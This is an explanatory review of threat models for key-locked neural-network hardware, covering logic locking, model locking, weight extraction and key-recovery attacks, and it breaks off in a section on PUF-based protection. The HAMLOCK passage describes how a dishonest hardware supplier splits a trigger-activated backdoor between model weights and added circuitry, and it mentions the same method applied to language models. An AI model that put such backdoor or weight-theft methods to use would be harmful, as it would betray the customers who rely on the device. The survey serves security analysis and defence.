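# Threat models for encrypted neural-network hardware: attacker knowledge, netlist extraction and secret keys

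## How a neural network becomes a circuit, and where a key enters

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input. Most networks run as software on general-purpose processors. When a network must run fast or on little power, engineers put it on a chip they have designed or configured for it. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) lists particle-physics experiments, self-driving cars, heart monitors and space missions among the uses. Anyone who buys such a device has the circuit, and often the numbers too. One defence is a secret key. The designer adds parts to the circuit, or changes the network itself, so that the chip computes correctly only when it holds the right string of bits.

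*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for owners to protect their models this way. Training a model takes a lot of data, expertise and computing time, so a copy is worth stealing. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also craft inputs that fool it or reconstruct examples from its training data.

People often confuse two very different attacks on this hardware. Reverse engineering recovers the circuit from a device, whereas most attacks on the key assume that the attacker already has the circuit or the published model. An attacker who can do one cannot necessarily do the other, and the steps that turn a network into a chip help show why.

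### One neuron, from weights to gates

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function (Forcha, Kajekusumadhar and colleagues, 2026, *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs*). The sum is called the pre-activation value, z. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

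For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights 3 and −2, and bias 1 computes z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. For inputs 2 and 1, z is 5 and the neuron outputs 5. For inputs 1 and 3, z is −2 and the output is 0.

The training software stores this neuron as three numbers in a file. hls4ml, an open-source tool first presented for experiments at CERN, reads such a file and writes C++-style code. A compiler then turns that code into a hardware description, which is text in a language such as Verilog that specifies registers and the logic between them. During this process, someone has to decide how many bits each number gets. In this example, each input is a whole number from 0 to 3, which takes two bits.

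The next step is synthesis, which *UNSAIL* (2020) likens to compiling: a program turns the description of behaviour into an optimised arrangement of logic gates. Most constant weights are no longer stored as numbers after this step. In hls4ml's low-latency setting, as Schulte and colleagues explain, the compiler deletes multiplications by zero and can replace multiplications by other constants with shifts and additions. Three times x₁ becomes x₁ shifted one binary place to the left, plus x₁, so the weight 3 is present only in how the adder is wired. Twice x₂ is a shift alone, which needs only wiring. The ReLU becomes a multiplexer, a switch that passes either z or 0 depending on z's sign bit.

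Synthesis produces a gate-level netlist, which lists gates, storage elements and the wires between them. It omits much of what the designer wrote. Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* that the netlist loses module boundaries and any record of which wires together carry one number and how those wires are ordered. Synthesis tools may also merge logic from separate modules or duplicate whole sub-circuits. One netlist they recovered, from a small chip in the iPhone 7, has 5,046 unlabelled gates.

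The next step depends on the type of chip. For an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), the foundry fixes the logic at manufacture. The designer converts the netlist into a layout, the geometric plan of the chip, and sends it to the foundry. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the user sets the logic after manufacture by loading a configuration file called the bitstream.

Much of an FPGA consists of look-up tables, or LUTs. A LUT is a small memory that uses its input signals as an address and outputs the bit stored there. In the teaching example of *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018), a two-input LUT has four configuration bits. Setting them to 0, 0, 0, 1 makes it an AND gate, and setting them to 0, 1, 1, 0 makes it an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. The vendor's tool fits the netlist into LUTs and other blocks, picks the wires that join them, and writes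 the bitstream. *ARIANNA* (2025) explains that each bit of the bitstream sets some part of the fabric, such as a routing switch or a bit stored in a LUT.

LUTs can also store a neuron's outputs directly, which avoids the arithmetic. With two-bit inputs, the example neuron reads four bits, so a designer can tabulate its output for all 16 possible inputs. The largest output is 10, which takes four bits, so at most four LUTs can hold the entire neuron, including the multiplication, sum, bias and ReLU. *PixLUT* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) gives the general rule. A neuron that reads k values of b bits each has a truth table of 2^(kb) rows, and since current FPGA logic uses six-input LUTs of 64 bits, each output bit fits in a single LUT if kb is at most 6. *PolyLUT* (2025) notes that beyond that limit, the number of LUTs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A neuron with eight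 eight-bit inputs, for example, would need a table of 2^64 rows.

Soegeng and colleagues built whole image classifiers this way, using 264,000 to 696,000 LUTs. The classifiers take 59 to 75 nanoseconds per image. Accuracy is 74.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but only 11.1% on the thousand classes of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels. So a network can be built entirely from logic, though for now that suits small networks and easy tasks.

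### Where the weights sit

A thief gains more from a circuit that contains the network's weights, as hls4ml designs do. *Neural Network Acceleration on MPSoC board* (Ezzaoui Rahali, Dave and colleagues, 2025) stresses that any retraining requires generating and loading a new bitstream, because hls4ml embeds every parameter during synthesis. This is true even of the tool's resource-saving setting, which stores weights as ordinary numbers in on-chip memory instead of converting them into adders. Anyone who fully decodes such a device's bitstream therefore gets both the architecture and the weights.

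A general accelerator does not have the weights built into its circuit, which is typically a grid of identical multiply-and-add units that can process any weights. Large networks do not fit on the chip, so their weights are stored in separate memory chips and travel to the accelerator over a bus (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*). Even a perfect netlist of this accelerator would contain no information about the model. But an attacker who can probe the bus or read the memory chips may get the weights without examining any gates, unless the owner has protected them on the bus and in memory.

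Some designs fall in between. SNL, a library from the American accelerator laboratory SLAC, fixes a network's layers in the FPGA but loads the weights while the device is running. *FPGA-Accelerated Real-Time Beam Emission Spectroscopy Diagnostics at DIII-D* (2025) used SNL for plasma measurements and verified the weight reloading in hardware. An attacker who recovered the netlist of such a design would learn the architecture but would still have to find the weights.

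The choice also affects where a key can act. When a neuron has its own piece of circuit, the designer can put a key-controlled gate in that piece. In a shared accelerator, thousands of neurons pass through the same units in turn, so the hardware needs a way to select which ones to alter. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts locking units at the output of the grid and uses a small controller to trigger them when a protected neuron passes through.

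### Three things called encryption

Writers on this subject use "encryption" loosely, for at least three techniques that protect different objects.

Stored weights can be encrypted in the ordinary sense, so that the file is unreadable at rest and the device decrypts it before use. Li and colleagues argue in *LLA* that restoring the model before every execution is slow and exposes it to side-channel attacks, which exploit information leaked through power use, timing and similar signals. Bitstream encryption, which many FPGA vendors offer, also encrypts the weights when they are part of the configured circuit. With either method, the running device contains the unencrypted weights.

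Model locking makes the network's weights or activations depend on a key that the hardware holds. The owner can publish the altered weights for anyone to download. The hardware applies the key during the calculation, neuron by neuron, without a decryption step. Li and colleagues (2024) somewhat confusingly call this "logic locking on deep neural networks", because the method comes from techniques for protecting circuits.

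Logic locking proper adds key-controlled gates to a circuit, whatever the circuit is for. Pearce, Karri and Tan (2022), in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*, date it to 2008 and note that the literature also calls it logic encryption or logic obfuscation. The locked circuit runs without the correct key but computes the wrong function; none of it is ciphertext. Neural hardware can be locked too, and *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) considers locks inside a neuron's multiplier or its activation circuit. A wrong key in an accelerator locked this way can make any network loaded onto it give wrong results, whereas a locked model gives wrong results on any chip that lacks its key, even a chip with no locked logic.

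Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, lets a computer calculate directly on encrypted data and return an encrypted result without seeing the plain values. In *LLA*, Li and colleagues consider its overhead too high to be practical for AI models. The term sometimes appears alongside "logic locking", as in *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026), but in the rest of this field a "locked" network or circuit does not compute on ciphertext.

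### A flipped sign and a flipped wire

The simplest form of model locking gives a neuron one key bit, K, which reverses the sign of the neuron's pre-activation value when K = 1 and leaves it unchanged when K = 0. In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues write this as z = (−1)ᴷ(Ax + b), where A is the weights, x the inputs and b the bias.

Suppose the owner wants the neuron from before, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, and has chosen K = 1. The owner then publishes the weights −3 and 2, with bias −1. Only a chip with K = 1 undoes the sign reversal.

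| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Sum from the published weights | Output, K = 1 (right) | Output, K = 0 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong key gives the wrong output for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. The exception is the last row, where z is zero and has no sign to flip. The published weights alone do not show whether the neuron is locked, since −3, 2 and −1 are plausible values for an unlocked neuron. In a real scheme, the owner fixes the key before training, and training adapts the weights to it.

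In logic locking, the designer cuts a wire and inserts an XOR gate, called the key gate, which takes the wire's signal and a key bit as inputs. If the key bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged. If the key bit is 1, the gate inverts the signal. Pearce and colleagues show this on a toy circuit that computes (a AND b) OR c, with the key gate on the wire between the AND and OR gates.

| a | b | c | Wire before the key gate | Output, key 0 (right) | Output, key 1 (wrong) |
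|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong key inverts the wire in all eight rows, but the output is wrong in only four. When c is 1, the OR gate outputs 1 whatever the wire's value, so the error doesn't reach the output. How far an error spreads depends on the logic downstream of it, and a circuit with a few wrong key bits may still give correct outputs on many inputs.

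An XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs agree, works the same way with the key values reversed, so its correct key bit is 1. If nothing else is added, an attacker could read the key bit from the type of gate. A designer can prevent this by placing an inverter next to the gate, which flips the correct key bit.

The two examples use similar hardware. Computers usually negate a binary number by inverting all its bits and adding one, so a sign-flipping unit can be a row of XOR gates that share one key bit, followed by an adder. The examples differ in what is made to fit the key, which is the trained weights in model locking and the surrounding gates in logic locking.

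### Who handles the design

A model owner trains the network and, if the model is locked, chooses its key. A circuit designer writes the hardware description, often using blocks from other firms, and chooses the key if the logic is locked. Tool vendors supply the synthesis and bitstream-generation software, which takes the complete design as input. The foundry manufactures the chip. A cloud host may store the weights or run the hardware for others, and the end user has the finished device or sends it queries. Any threat model must first specify which of these parties are trusted.

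For an ASIC, *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes the usual sequence. The designer sends the foundry a locked layout without the key, gets the chips back, and only then writes the key into tamper-proof memory, which should resist any attempt to read it. A dishonest foundry can work back from the layout to the locked netlist, but at that stage it has no working chip. Such an attacker is "oracle-less", an oracle being a working, correctly keyed device that the attacker can query but not open. An attack that compares the locked design with an oracle's answers is "oracle-guided". According to *UNSAIL*, attackers have to buy their oracle on the open market some time after fabrication, whereas an oracle-less attack can start while the chips are still being made.

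FPGAs change the threat model because the foundry makes a blank part and doesn't need to see the design. This largely removes the adversary that logic locking was invented to stop. The main threat is instead anyone who can get the bitstream, which for many FPGAs is stored in a separate memory chip on the same board. *LLA*, by Li and colleagues, lists several places to keep a key, including tamper-proof memory, a dedicated security chip, a circuit that derives the key from tiny manufacturing variations, and the FPGA bitstream. But Klix and colleagues assume that an attacker can generally obtain the bitstream in plain form, which would expose any key stored there.

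## What published threat models assume about parties, knowledge and keys

A threat model is the part of a security paper that states who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can read, measure or query. Every later result depends on it, because a lock that stops someone who has only bought the chip may not stop someone who also has some of the owner's training data.

Papers often describe the attacker's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use these terms differently. *SoK*, Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks that extract models from neural-network hardware, gives the usual definitions. Black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs, white-box attackers have the full architecture and parameters, and grey-box access covers anything in between. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues, 2022) calls its scenario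 white-box because the attacker has the architecture, the netlist and a working chip, although the weights stay secret. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) calls its scenario grey-box, although the attacker knows every logic gate. It is therefore better to compare threat models by each thing the attacker has than by these labels.

### Getting a netlist and getting a key

Query attacks and machine-learning attacks normally start from a netlist and produce a key, although people sometimes list them with reverse engineering as ways to get a netlist.

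An ASIC's netlist can come from a dishonest foundry or, as *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* notes, from a buyer who takes apart a finished chip. The oracle-guided attacker in *UNSAIL* buys two chips, one to take apart and one to query. In *GNNUnlock* (2020), the attacker is in the foundry and extracts the netlist from the mask data before attacking the lock. The extracted netlist is still locked. It includes the wires that carry the key bits but not their values, because those are in a memory that the attacker supposedly cannot read.

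The toy circuit from earlier, (a AND b) OR c with one key gate, shows why a query attack needs the netlist. An attacker who has the netlist can calculate that the input 0, 0, 0 produces an output of 0 if the key is 0 and 1 if the key is 1. The working chip outputs 0, so the key is 0. Without the netlist, the attacker would learn only one row of the truth table and nothing about the key.

For a very small circuit, the truth table may be enough. The two-input neuron described earlier has 16 possible inputs, so 16 queries give its full truth table. A synthesis tool can turn that table into a netlist, though probably not the designer's. But an image classifier that takes 28 by 28 pixels of eight bits each has 2^6272 possible inputs, too many to query.

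An oracle-less attacker looks for traces that the locking process left in the netlist's structure. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) shows that making a locked netlist readable does not unlock it. Language-model agents turned locked netlists back into readable hardware descriptions, with proofs that each description matched its locked circuit. The descriptions still contained the key inputs, and none recovered the original design. Some models then guessed keys correctly, but an oracle-less attacker could not have confirmed those guesses, because checking them required the original designs.

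Neural networks allow two further attacks. If the owner has published a locked model, a query attack can start from its weights and needs no netlist. An attacker can also use distillation, which trains a new model to imitate a device's answers and needs neither the netlist nor the key.

| Route | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | A layout, a chip or a bitstream | A netlist, still locked if the design was locked |
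| Oracle-guided attack on a circuit | A locked netlist and a working chip | A key |
| Query attack on a locked model | The published weights and a working device | A key |
| Oracle-less attack on a circuit | A locked netlist | A guess at the key, without confirmation |
| Distillation | A working device and suitable inputs | A new model that needs no key |

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Researchers on logic locking assume that the attacker knows a great deal, and they justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle. As *Hide & Seek* (2022) puts it, designers should assume that an attacker knows everything about the system except the secret key.

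A designer can pick a new key for the next product, but the locking algorithm usually stays the same and often appears in a published paper or in a tool that many firms use. If a lock's security depends on keeping the algorithm secret, one employee who leaks it can undo the lock for every product that uses it.

Anyone who has the netlist can find the key inputs and trace each one to its key gate, because the netlist lists the wires that carry key bits from memory to the key gates. Both *Hide & Seek* and *GNNUnlock* assume the attacker can do this. The attacker in *GNNUnlock* also knows the library of standard gates, the synthesis settings and, for one locking scheme, the numerical setting that determines which inputs the lock corrupts.

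The survey *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) lists four common assumptions: the attacker has the locked netlist, knows where the key inputs are, knows the locking scheme, and has a working chip. Attacks differ mainly in whether they assume a working chip. According to the survey, that assumption is reasonable for mass-produced devices but often not for security-critical ones made in small numbers. An attacker with only a few correct input-output pairs, such as factory test patterns, still counts as oracle-guided.

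Researchers who protect weights apply Kerckhoffs's principle with the weights in place of the key. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) treat the algorithm, the data flow and the pipelining as public and only the trained parameters as secret. In *BoMaNet*, they compare their attacker to someone who knows how a cipher works but lacks its key.

Network weights differ from a cipher key in that a thief can profit from an approximate copy. A key with one wrong bit is normally useless, but a network whose weights are slightly wrong may classify almost as well as the original. The assumption that an attacker knows every gate but no weights suits only some circuits. It holds for the network in *BoMaNet*, which keeps its weights in a protected memory, apart from the gates that process them. In an hls4ml design that turns weights into adders, however, anyone who knew every gate would also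 know the weights.

### Ten threat models compared

In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, the attacker is a malicious user or insider who has downloaded the complete locked model and can query a working device. The researchers point out that the designers of the original locking scheme also gave the attacker part of the training data. In *LLA*, Li and colleagues let users, cloud hosts and network providers collude, and give them a small share of the training data, but assume the attacker cannot run an unauthorised model on the keyed hardware. An attacker who could do so could choose weights that make the effect of each key bit visible in the output.

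*Designing ML-Resilient Locking at Register-Transfer Level* (Sisejkovic, Collini and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker in the supply chain who has a locked netlist but no working chip. The attacker knows the locking algorithm and the locations of the key pins. To give the attack its best chance, the paper also assumes that the attacker can reverse-engineer the gates into an exact copy of the designer's locked source code.

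*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* assumes the attacker is a foundry that has the locked netlist and a working chip but needs no access to the internals of any model. The foundry searches for a wrong key that makes an accelerator misclassify a chosen class of inputs while barely reducing accuracy on the others, then sells chips with that key in them.

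Other attackers want the weights themselves. In *MaskedNet* and *BoMaNet*, the attacker measures how much power the device draws. In SEAL, the scheme from *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020), the attacker taps the bus between the accelerator and its memory chips. In *SNNGX* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker opens the chip and reads the memory cells directly.

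Grailoo and colleagues describe an attacker who ignores the key and copies the model by distillation. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a supplier who already has the model and wants to sabotage it.

A dash in the table means that the item does not apply or that the authors neither grant nor rule it out.

| Work | Untrusted party | Goal | Architecture | Weights | Netlist | Training data | Working device | What stays secret |
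|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | End user or insider | Correct key | Yes | Yes, in locked form | – | Not needed | Queries | Key |
| Li and colleagues, *LLA* | Users, cloud and network providers | Key, or a usable model without it | Yes | Yes, in locked form | – | A small share | Queries | Key |
| Sisejkovic and colleagues | Foundry or design house | Correct key | – | – | Yes | – | No | Key |
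| *Exploiting Logic Locking* | Foundry | A wrong key that acts as a backdoor | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | – | Queries | Correct key |
| Grailoo and colleagues | Holder of a deployed chip | Copy by distillation | Yes | No | Yes | Up to the whole dataset, as queries | Queries | Weights |
| Dubey and colleagues, *MaskedNet* | Anyone able to measure power | Weights and biases | Yes | No | Design details | – | Inputs and power readings | Trained parameters |
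| Dubey and colleagues, *BoMaNet* | Anyone able to measure power | Weights and biases | Yes | No | Yes, every gate | – | Queries and power readings | Trained parameters |
| Zuo and colleagues, SEAL | Anyone who can tap the memory bus | Copy, or inputs that fool the model | Yes | The unencrypted part | – | 5,000 similar images | Queries and bus traffic | Encrypted weights |
| Wong and colleagues, SNNGX | Anyone who can open the chip | Clone | Yes | Yes, with some signs flipped | – | No | Physical access | Positions of the flips |
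| Amgain and colleagues, HAMLOCK | Hardware supplier | Hidden backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes, or layout | A handful of inputs | Builds it | Nothing about the model |

In *SNNGX*, Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the private training samples and so cannot retrain the model. They cite European data-protection law and trade secrecy. But a thief with a working device may not need the owner's data. In Zuo and colleagues' test, the attacker starts with 5,000 images that the owner's model never saw, generates 40,000 more from them, and uses the device to supply the labels. Data-protection law would do little to stop this. The assumption in *SNNGX* is reasonable only when the attacker has no working device or cannot find suitable inputs.

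### What a hidden location is worth

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the locations of a lock are public. Some neural-network schemes depend on keeping them hidden, and *SNNGX* makes it possible to calculate how much security that secrecy adds.

The scheme protects spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses. Their weights are stored in resistive memory, which holds data without power, so an attacker can read them from a chip that is switched off. The owner flips the sign bits of a few weights in one layer. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates over many rounds, chooses these weights so that a few flips greatly reduce accuracy. In a network that recognises hand gestures, Wong and colleagues flipped 17 of the 1,152 weights in the first layer. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.1%, the same as random guessing among eleven classes.

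The secret key in *SNNGX* is the list of flipped positions, stored as a map with a 1 at every flip. An attacker who learned the 17 positions could recover the original model by flipping those signs back, with only one candidate to try. If each position instead had a separate secret bit that said whether the owner had flipped that weight, an attacker who knew the positions would have 2^17, or 131,072, combinations to try. A modern graphics card could try them all in under a minute at the speed the researchers estimate.

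If the positions stay hidden, the attacker has to find the right 17 of 1,152 weights. There are about 2.8 × 10^37 (roughly 2^124) ways to choose them, so the hidden positions amount to about 124 bits.

That figure applies only if the attacker wants the exact original. When the researchers restored the five most useful of the 17 signs, accuracy came back to 40%. An attacker looking for only those five has far fewer sets to try.

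| What the attacker knows or needs | Candidates | Equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the flipped positions in *SNNGX* | 1 | 0 |
| Knows 17 positions, each with a separate secret bit | 131,072 | 17 |
| Does not know the positions, needs all 17 flips | About 2.8 × 10^37 | 124 |
| Does not know the positions, settles for five flips | About 1.7 × 10^13 | 44 |

Wong and colleagues estimate that one high-end graphics card could test about 6,900 candidates a second and would take 27 years to complete the five-flip search. Dividing the number of candidates by that speed gives about 77 years, but a hundred cards would still finish in less than a year. The researchers class this search as feasible. An eight-flip search would take one card hundreds of millions of years. The researchers recommend encrypting at least 30 weights in any protected layer.

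These estimates cover exhaustive search. The researchers also checked that the flipped weights do not have unusual values and that no single flip stands out in its effect, which makes the flips harder to find one at a time. They did not try a guided search, although the owner used one, with only 16 sample inputs, to find the damaging flips.

An attacker might also find the flipped weights without any search by measuring power, because the decryption circuit saves energy by switching on only at those weights. Reusing the model with different flips could also help an attacker. If an owner sold one batch of chips with 17 flips and another with 22 flips elsewhere in the same layer, anyone who read the memory of a chip from each batch would find 39 signs that differ. They would then only have to work out which chip had the flip in each case. That leaves at most 2^39 possibilities, and fewer if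 they know how many flips each chip has.

Hiding which neurons are protected adds less security against an attack that tests each neuron separately. In their 2024 attack, Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows which neurons are protected. An attacker without that knowledge could run the same test on every neuron, because an unprotected neuron behaves exactly like a protected one whose key bit is 0. The extra work would probably grow with the number of neurons, not with the number of possible sets of protected neurons.

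SEAL also encrypts only some of the weights, but its security does not depend on hiding which ones. Zuo and colleagues wanted partial encryption for speed. The memory bus of a graphics processor carries more than 160 gigabytes a second, while a typical encryption engine handles about eight, and encrypting everything cut the processor's speed on matrix multiplication by 45–54%. In most layers, SEAL therefore ranks the rows of weights by the sum of their absolute values and encrypts only the rows with the largest sums. It fully encrypts a few layers near the input and output.

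Encrypting the weights alone would not keep them secret. If a layer multiplies an input of 2 by a secret weight and the result is 6, anyone who sees the 2 and the 6 on the bus can work out that the weight is 3. SEAL therefore also encrypts the input channel that goes with each encrypted row.

Zuo and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and exactly which weights are encrypted. This attacker keeps the unencrypted weights fixed and trains the others on the device's outputs. The attacker can also infer from the selection rule that every encrypted row has a larger sum than every unencrypted one, but using this fact in training did not improve the stolen models. This threat model follows Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than that of *SNNGX*, because the attacker can know where the encrypted weights are without knowing their values.

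### When the supplier is the attacker

*HAMLOCK* assumes that the attacker is a dishonest hardware firm to which a company sends its neural network to be put on a custom chip. The firm has no lock to break, because the company gives it the architecture and weights it needs to build the accelerator. It also receives a few sample inputs to check that the chip works. It can alter the netlist or layout of an ASIC, or interfere with the software that generates the bitstream for an FPGA.

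Amgain and colleagues use this access to split a backdoor between the model and the chip. The supplier changes a few weights so that up to three neurons respond strongly when a trigger, such as a small red square, appears in an image. An added circuit reads a few bits of those neurons' activations. When they cross a threshold, a second circuit changes the output scores so that a chosen class ranks highest. On ordinary hardware, the altered model still classifies images with the trigger correctly, so inspecting the model reveals no backdoor. The attack succeeded every time on three standard image datasets, and the extra circuitry took as little as 0.01% more area and power.

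Amgain and colleagues consider two ways for the model to reach the supplier. In one, the customer downloads an already altered model from a public repository, which may have scanned it for backdoors. In the other, the customer trains a clean model and the supplier alters it after delivery. Either way, the customer can test the finished device only by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. The researchers argue that standard hardware tests would also miss the added circuits, because the trigger is too rare and the circuits are too small, but they did not run those tests. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) applies the same threat model to language models, again with a supplier who knows all the weights.

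### Assumptions that conflict

Logic locking also assumes a dishonest foundry, but one that steals the design without tampering with it. *Hide & Seek* gives the attacker the locked circuit and a working chip, but rules out inserting Trojans or probing the registers that hold the key. The lock depends on this restriction because a foundry that can add a few gates could add some that copy the key to an output pin once the designer has loaded it.

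Model locking requires more trust in the manufacturer. The chip has to store the key, apply it correctly and keep it secret, so whoever builds the key circuitry must be honest. Researchers who encrypt memory traffic make a similar assumption. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) treats everything on the accelerator chip as secure and everything outside it as hostile. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that the main chip may be compromised, and trusts a block of FPGA logic embedded in it to monitor the rest.

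An owner who combines several of these defences cannot assume that their guarantees add up. SEAL's encryption protects the weights from someone who taps the bus, but not from a supplier like the one in *HAMLOCK*, who needed the weights to build the device.

Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker can get inside the chip. Zuo and colleagues treat accelerator and memory chips as secure because they are usually well packaged. Wong and colleagues cite work that used a focused ion beam to mill away a chip's packaging and expose the circuits, and assume an attacker can read the weights with microprobes. If Wong and colleagues are right, a SEAL-protected chip is also at risk, because it must decrypt its weights before using them.

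But Wong and colleagues put their own key in a "secure memory" that the same attacker cannot read. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) similarly assumes that the attacker recovers the network's structure and stored parameters from resistive memory, but never gets a response from the circuit that derives the key from manufacturing variations. The distinction is partly justified, because that circuit produces the key only while the device is running, so a chip without power has no stored key to read. During a calculation, though, the key must exist somewhere as electrical signals, and the threat model simply assumes that the attacker cannot read them.

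Threat models for FPGAs differ on whether the bitstream can be read. Amgain and colleagues say that a customer cannot realistically check a returned FPGA, partly because the bitstream is typically encrypted and protected against reverse engineering. Klix and colleagues assume that an attacker can generally get the bitstream in plain form. Dubey and colleagues leave the issue out of *MaskedNet* because they consider it common to any system.

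*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) recommends assessing each FPGA platform separately, because a flaw in one device family need not exist in another. It also warns that bitstream encryption does not protect weights that the device loads from external memory. If a device's encryption has failed, a customer could search the bitstream for a supplier's Trojan, and a thief could search it for the key.

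## Keyed neural networks and the tests their designers ran

Since 2020, several groups have designed neural networks that work properly only with a secret key. The groups have tested these networks in similar ways, by running them with wrong keys, retraining them on part of the owner's data, or searching for the key. What these tests can show depends largely on what the key does to the weights.

### Flipping signs during training

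Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, introduced the Hardware Protected Neural Network, or HPNN. The owner picks some neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, and gives each one the sign-flipping key bit K described earlier:

z = (−1)ᴷ(Ax + b)

The flips stay in place throughout training, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with z, and let η be the step size. In an ordinary neuron, each step subtracts ηδx from the weights and ηδ from the bias. With a key, the chain rule of calculus adds the same sign as in the formula for z:

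A ← A − η(−1)ᴷδx

b ← b − η(−1)ᴷδ

Suppose an input is 2, δ is 0.5 and η is 0.1. An ordinary weight of 3 becomes 2.9, and its locked counterpart, −3 with K = 1, becomes −2.9. The two neurons remain mirror images throughout training. An owner could therefore train an ordinary network, then reverse the signs of the chosen neurons' weights and biases, and get the same result as training with the key from a mirrored starting point. Neither starting point is better, because training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive.

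The algebra weakens both sides of a disagreement about HPNN. In *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation*, Goldstein, Patil and colleagues (2021) object that the owner must retrain every model for each customer's key, but the owner can change the key without retraining. Li and colleagues consider the scheme that Goldstein's group proposed easier to remove, and they see HPNN's training as a strength because it entangles the key with the weights. However, the key is entangled with the weights only through a set of minus signs.

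Retraining does stop customers from comparing their files to find the flips, which they could do if an owner reused a model in the scheme by Wong and colleagues.

### Substituting every weight

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) leaves training unchanged and encrypts every weight afterwards. It uses the key schedule and the S-box from AES, the standard cipher. The key schedule expands a short master key into many subkeys, and the S-box is a fixed public table that replaces each byte with another.

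To lock a weight w, the owner combines it with a subkey k by XOR and looks up the result in the S-box. The device reverses these steps:

w′ = S[w ⊕ k]

w = S⁻¹[w′] ⊕ k

The user supplies the master key with every query, and the designers intend that the complete unlocked model never sits in memory. They contrast this with software that checks a product key once, which a thief can defeat by bypassing the check or copying the program after the check has passed.

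The same group published an extended version as *NN-Lock* (2022). 小俣 (2025), in *画像分類モデル保護手法のFPGA実装と検証*, a Japanese master's report, describes the algorithm in detail. Each weight is a one-byte integer from −128 to 127. The key schedule turns a 16-byte master key into 11 round keys of 16 bytes each, 176 bytes in all, and the first round key is the master key itself. Each weight uses one of these bytes, and after 176 weights the algorithm starts again with the same bytes.

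Suppose a weight is 5 and its key byte is 58. Their XOR is 63, which the AES table replaces with 117, the stored weight. The device looks up 117 in the inverse table, gets 63, and XORs it with whatever key byte it has.

| Key byte used to decrypt | Bits wrong | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | None | 5 |
| 59 | The lowest | 4 |
| 186 | The highest | −123 |

The S-box makes the stored weight look unrelated to the original. During decryption, however, the device applies the key after the inverse S-box, so the S-box does not spread errors in the key. A nearly correct key byte can therefore produce a nearly correct weight.

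### Swapping filters

Goldstein and colleagues designed their scheme for the neural processing units in phones. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers contain filters, small blocks of weights that each respond to a particular pattern. The owner lists pairs of filters, or pairs of rows or columns within filters, and each key bit determines whether the owner swaps one pair. All layers use the same key. The processor already has a unit that unpacks and reorders weights as they arrive, and the designers propose using it to undo the swaps.

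The list of pairs can be public, since only the key shows which swaps the owner made. The owner can give each customer a different key without retraining the network.

The designers also wanted to hide that the network was locked. A network that puts almost every picture in the same few classes is obviously broken, and they found that HPNN distorts the mix of answers in this way. Their preferred version uses a 128-bit key with 20 filter swaps and 108 row or column swaps. It makes the network less accurate but keeps its mix of answers closer to normal than filter swaps alone.

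### Tying weights to one chip

*A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a key from manufacturing variations. Given a string of bits, called a challenge, the PUF returns a response that differs from chip to chip.

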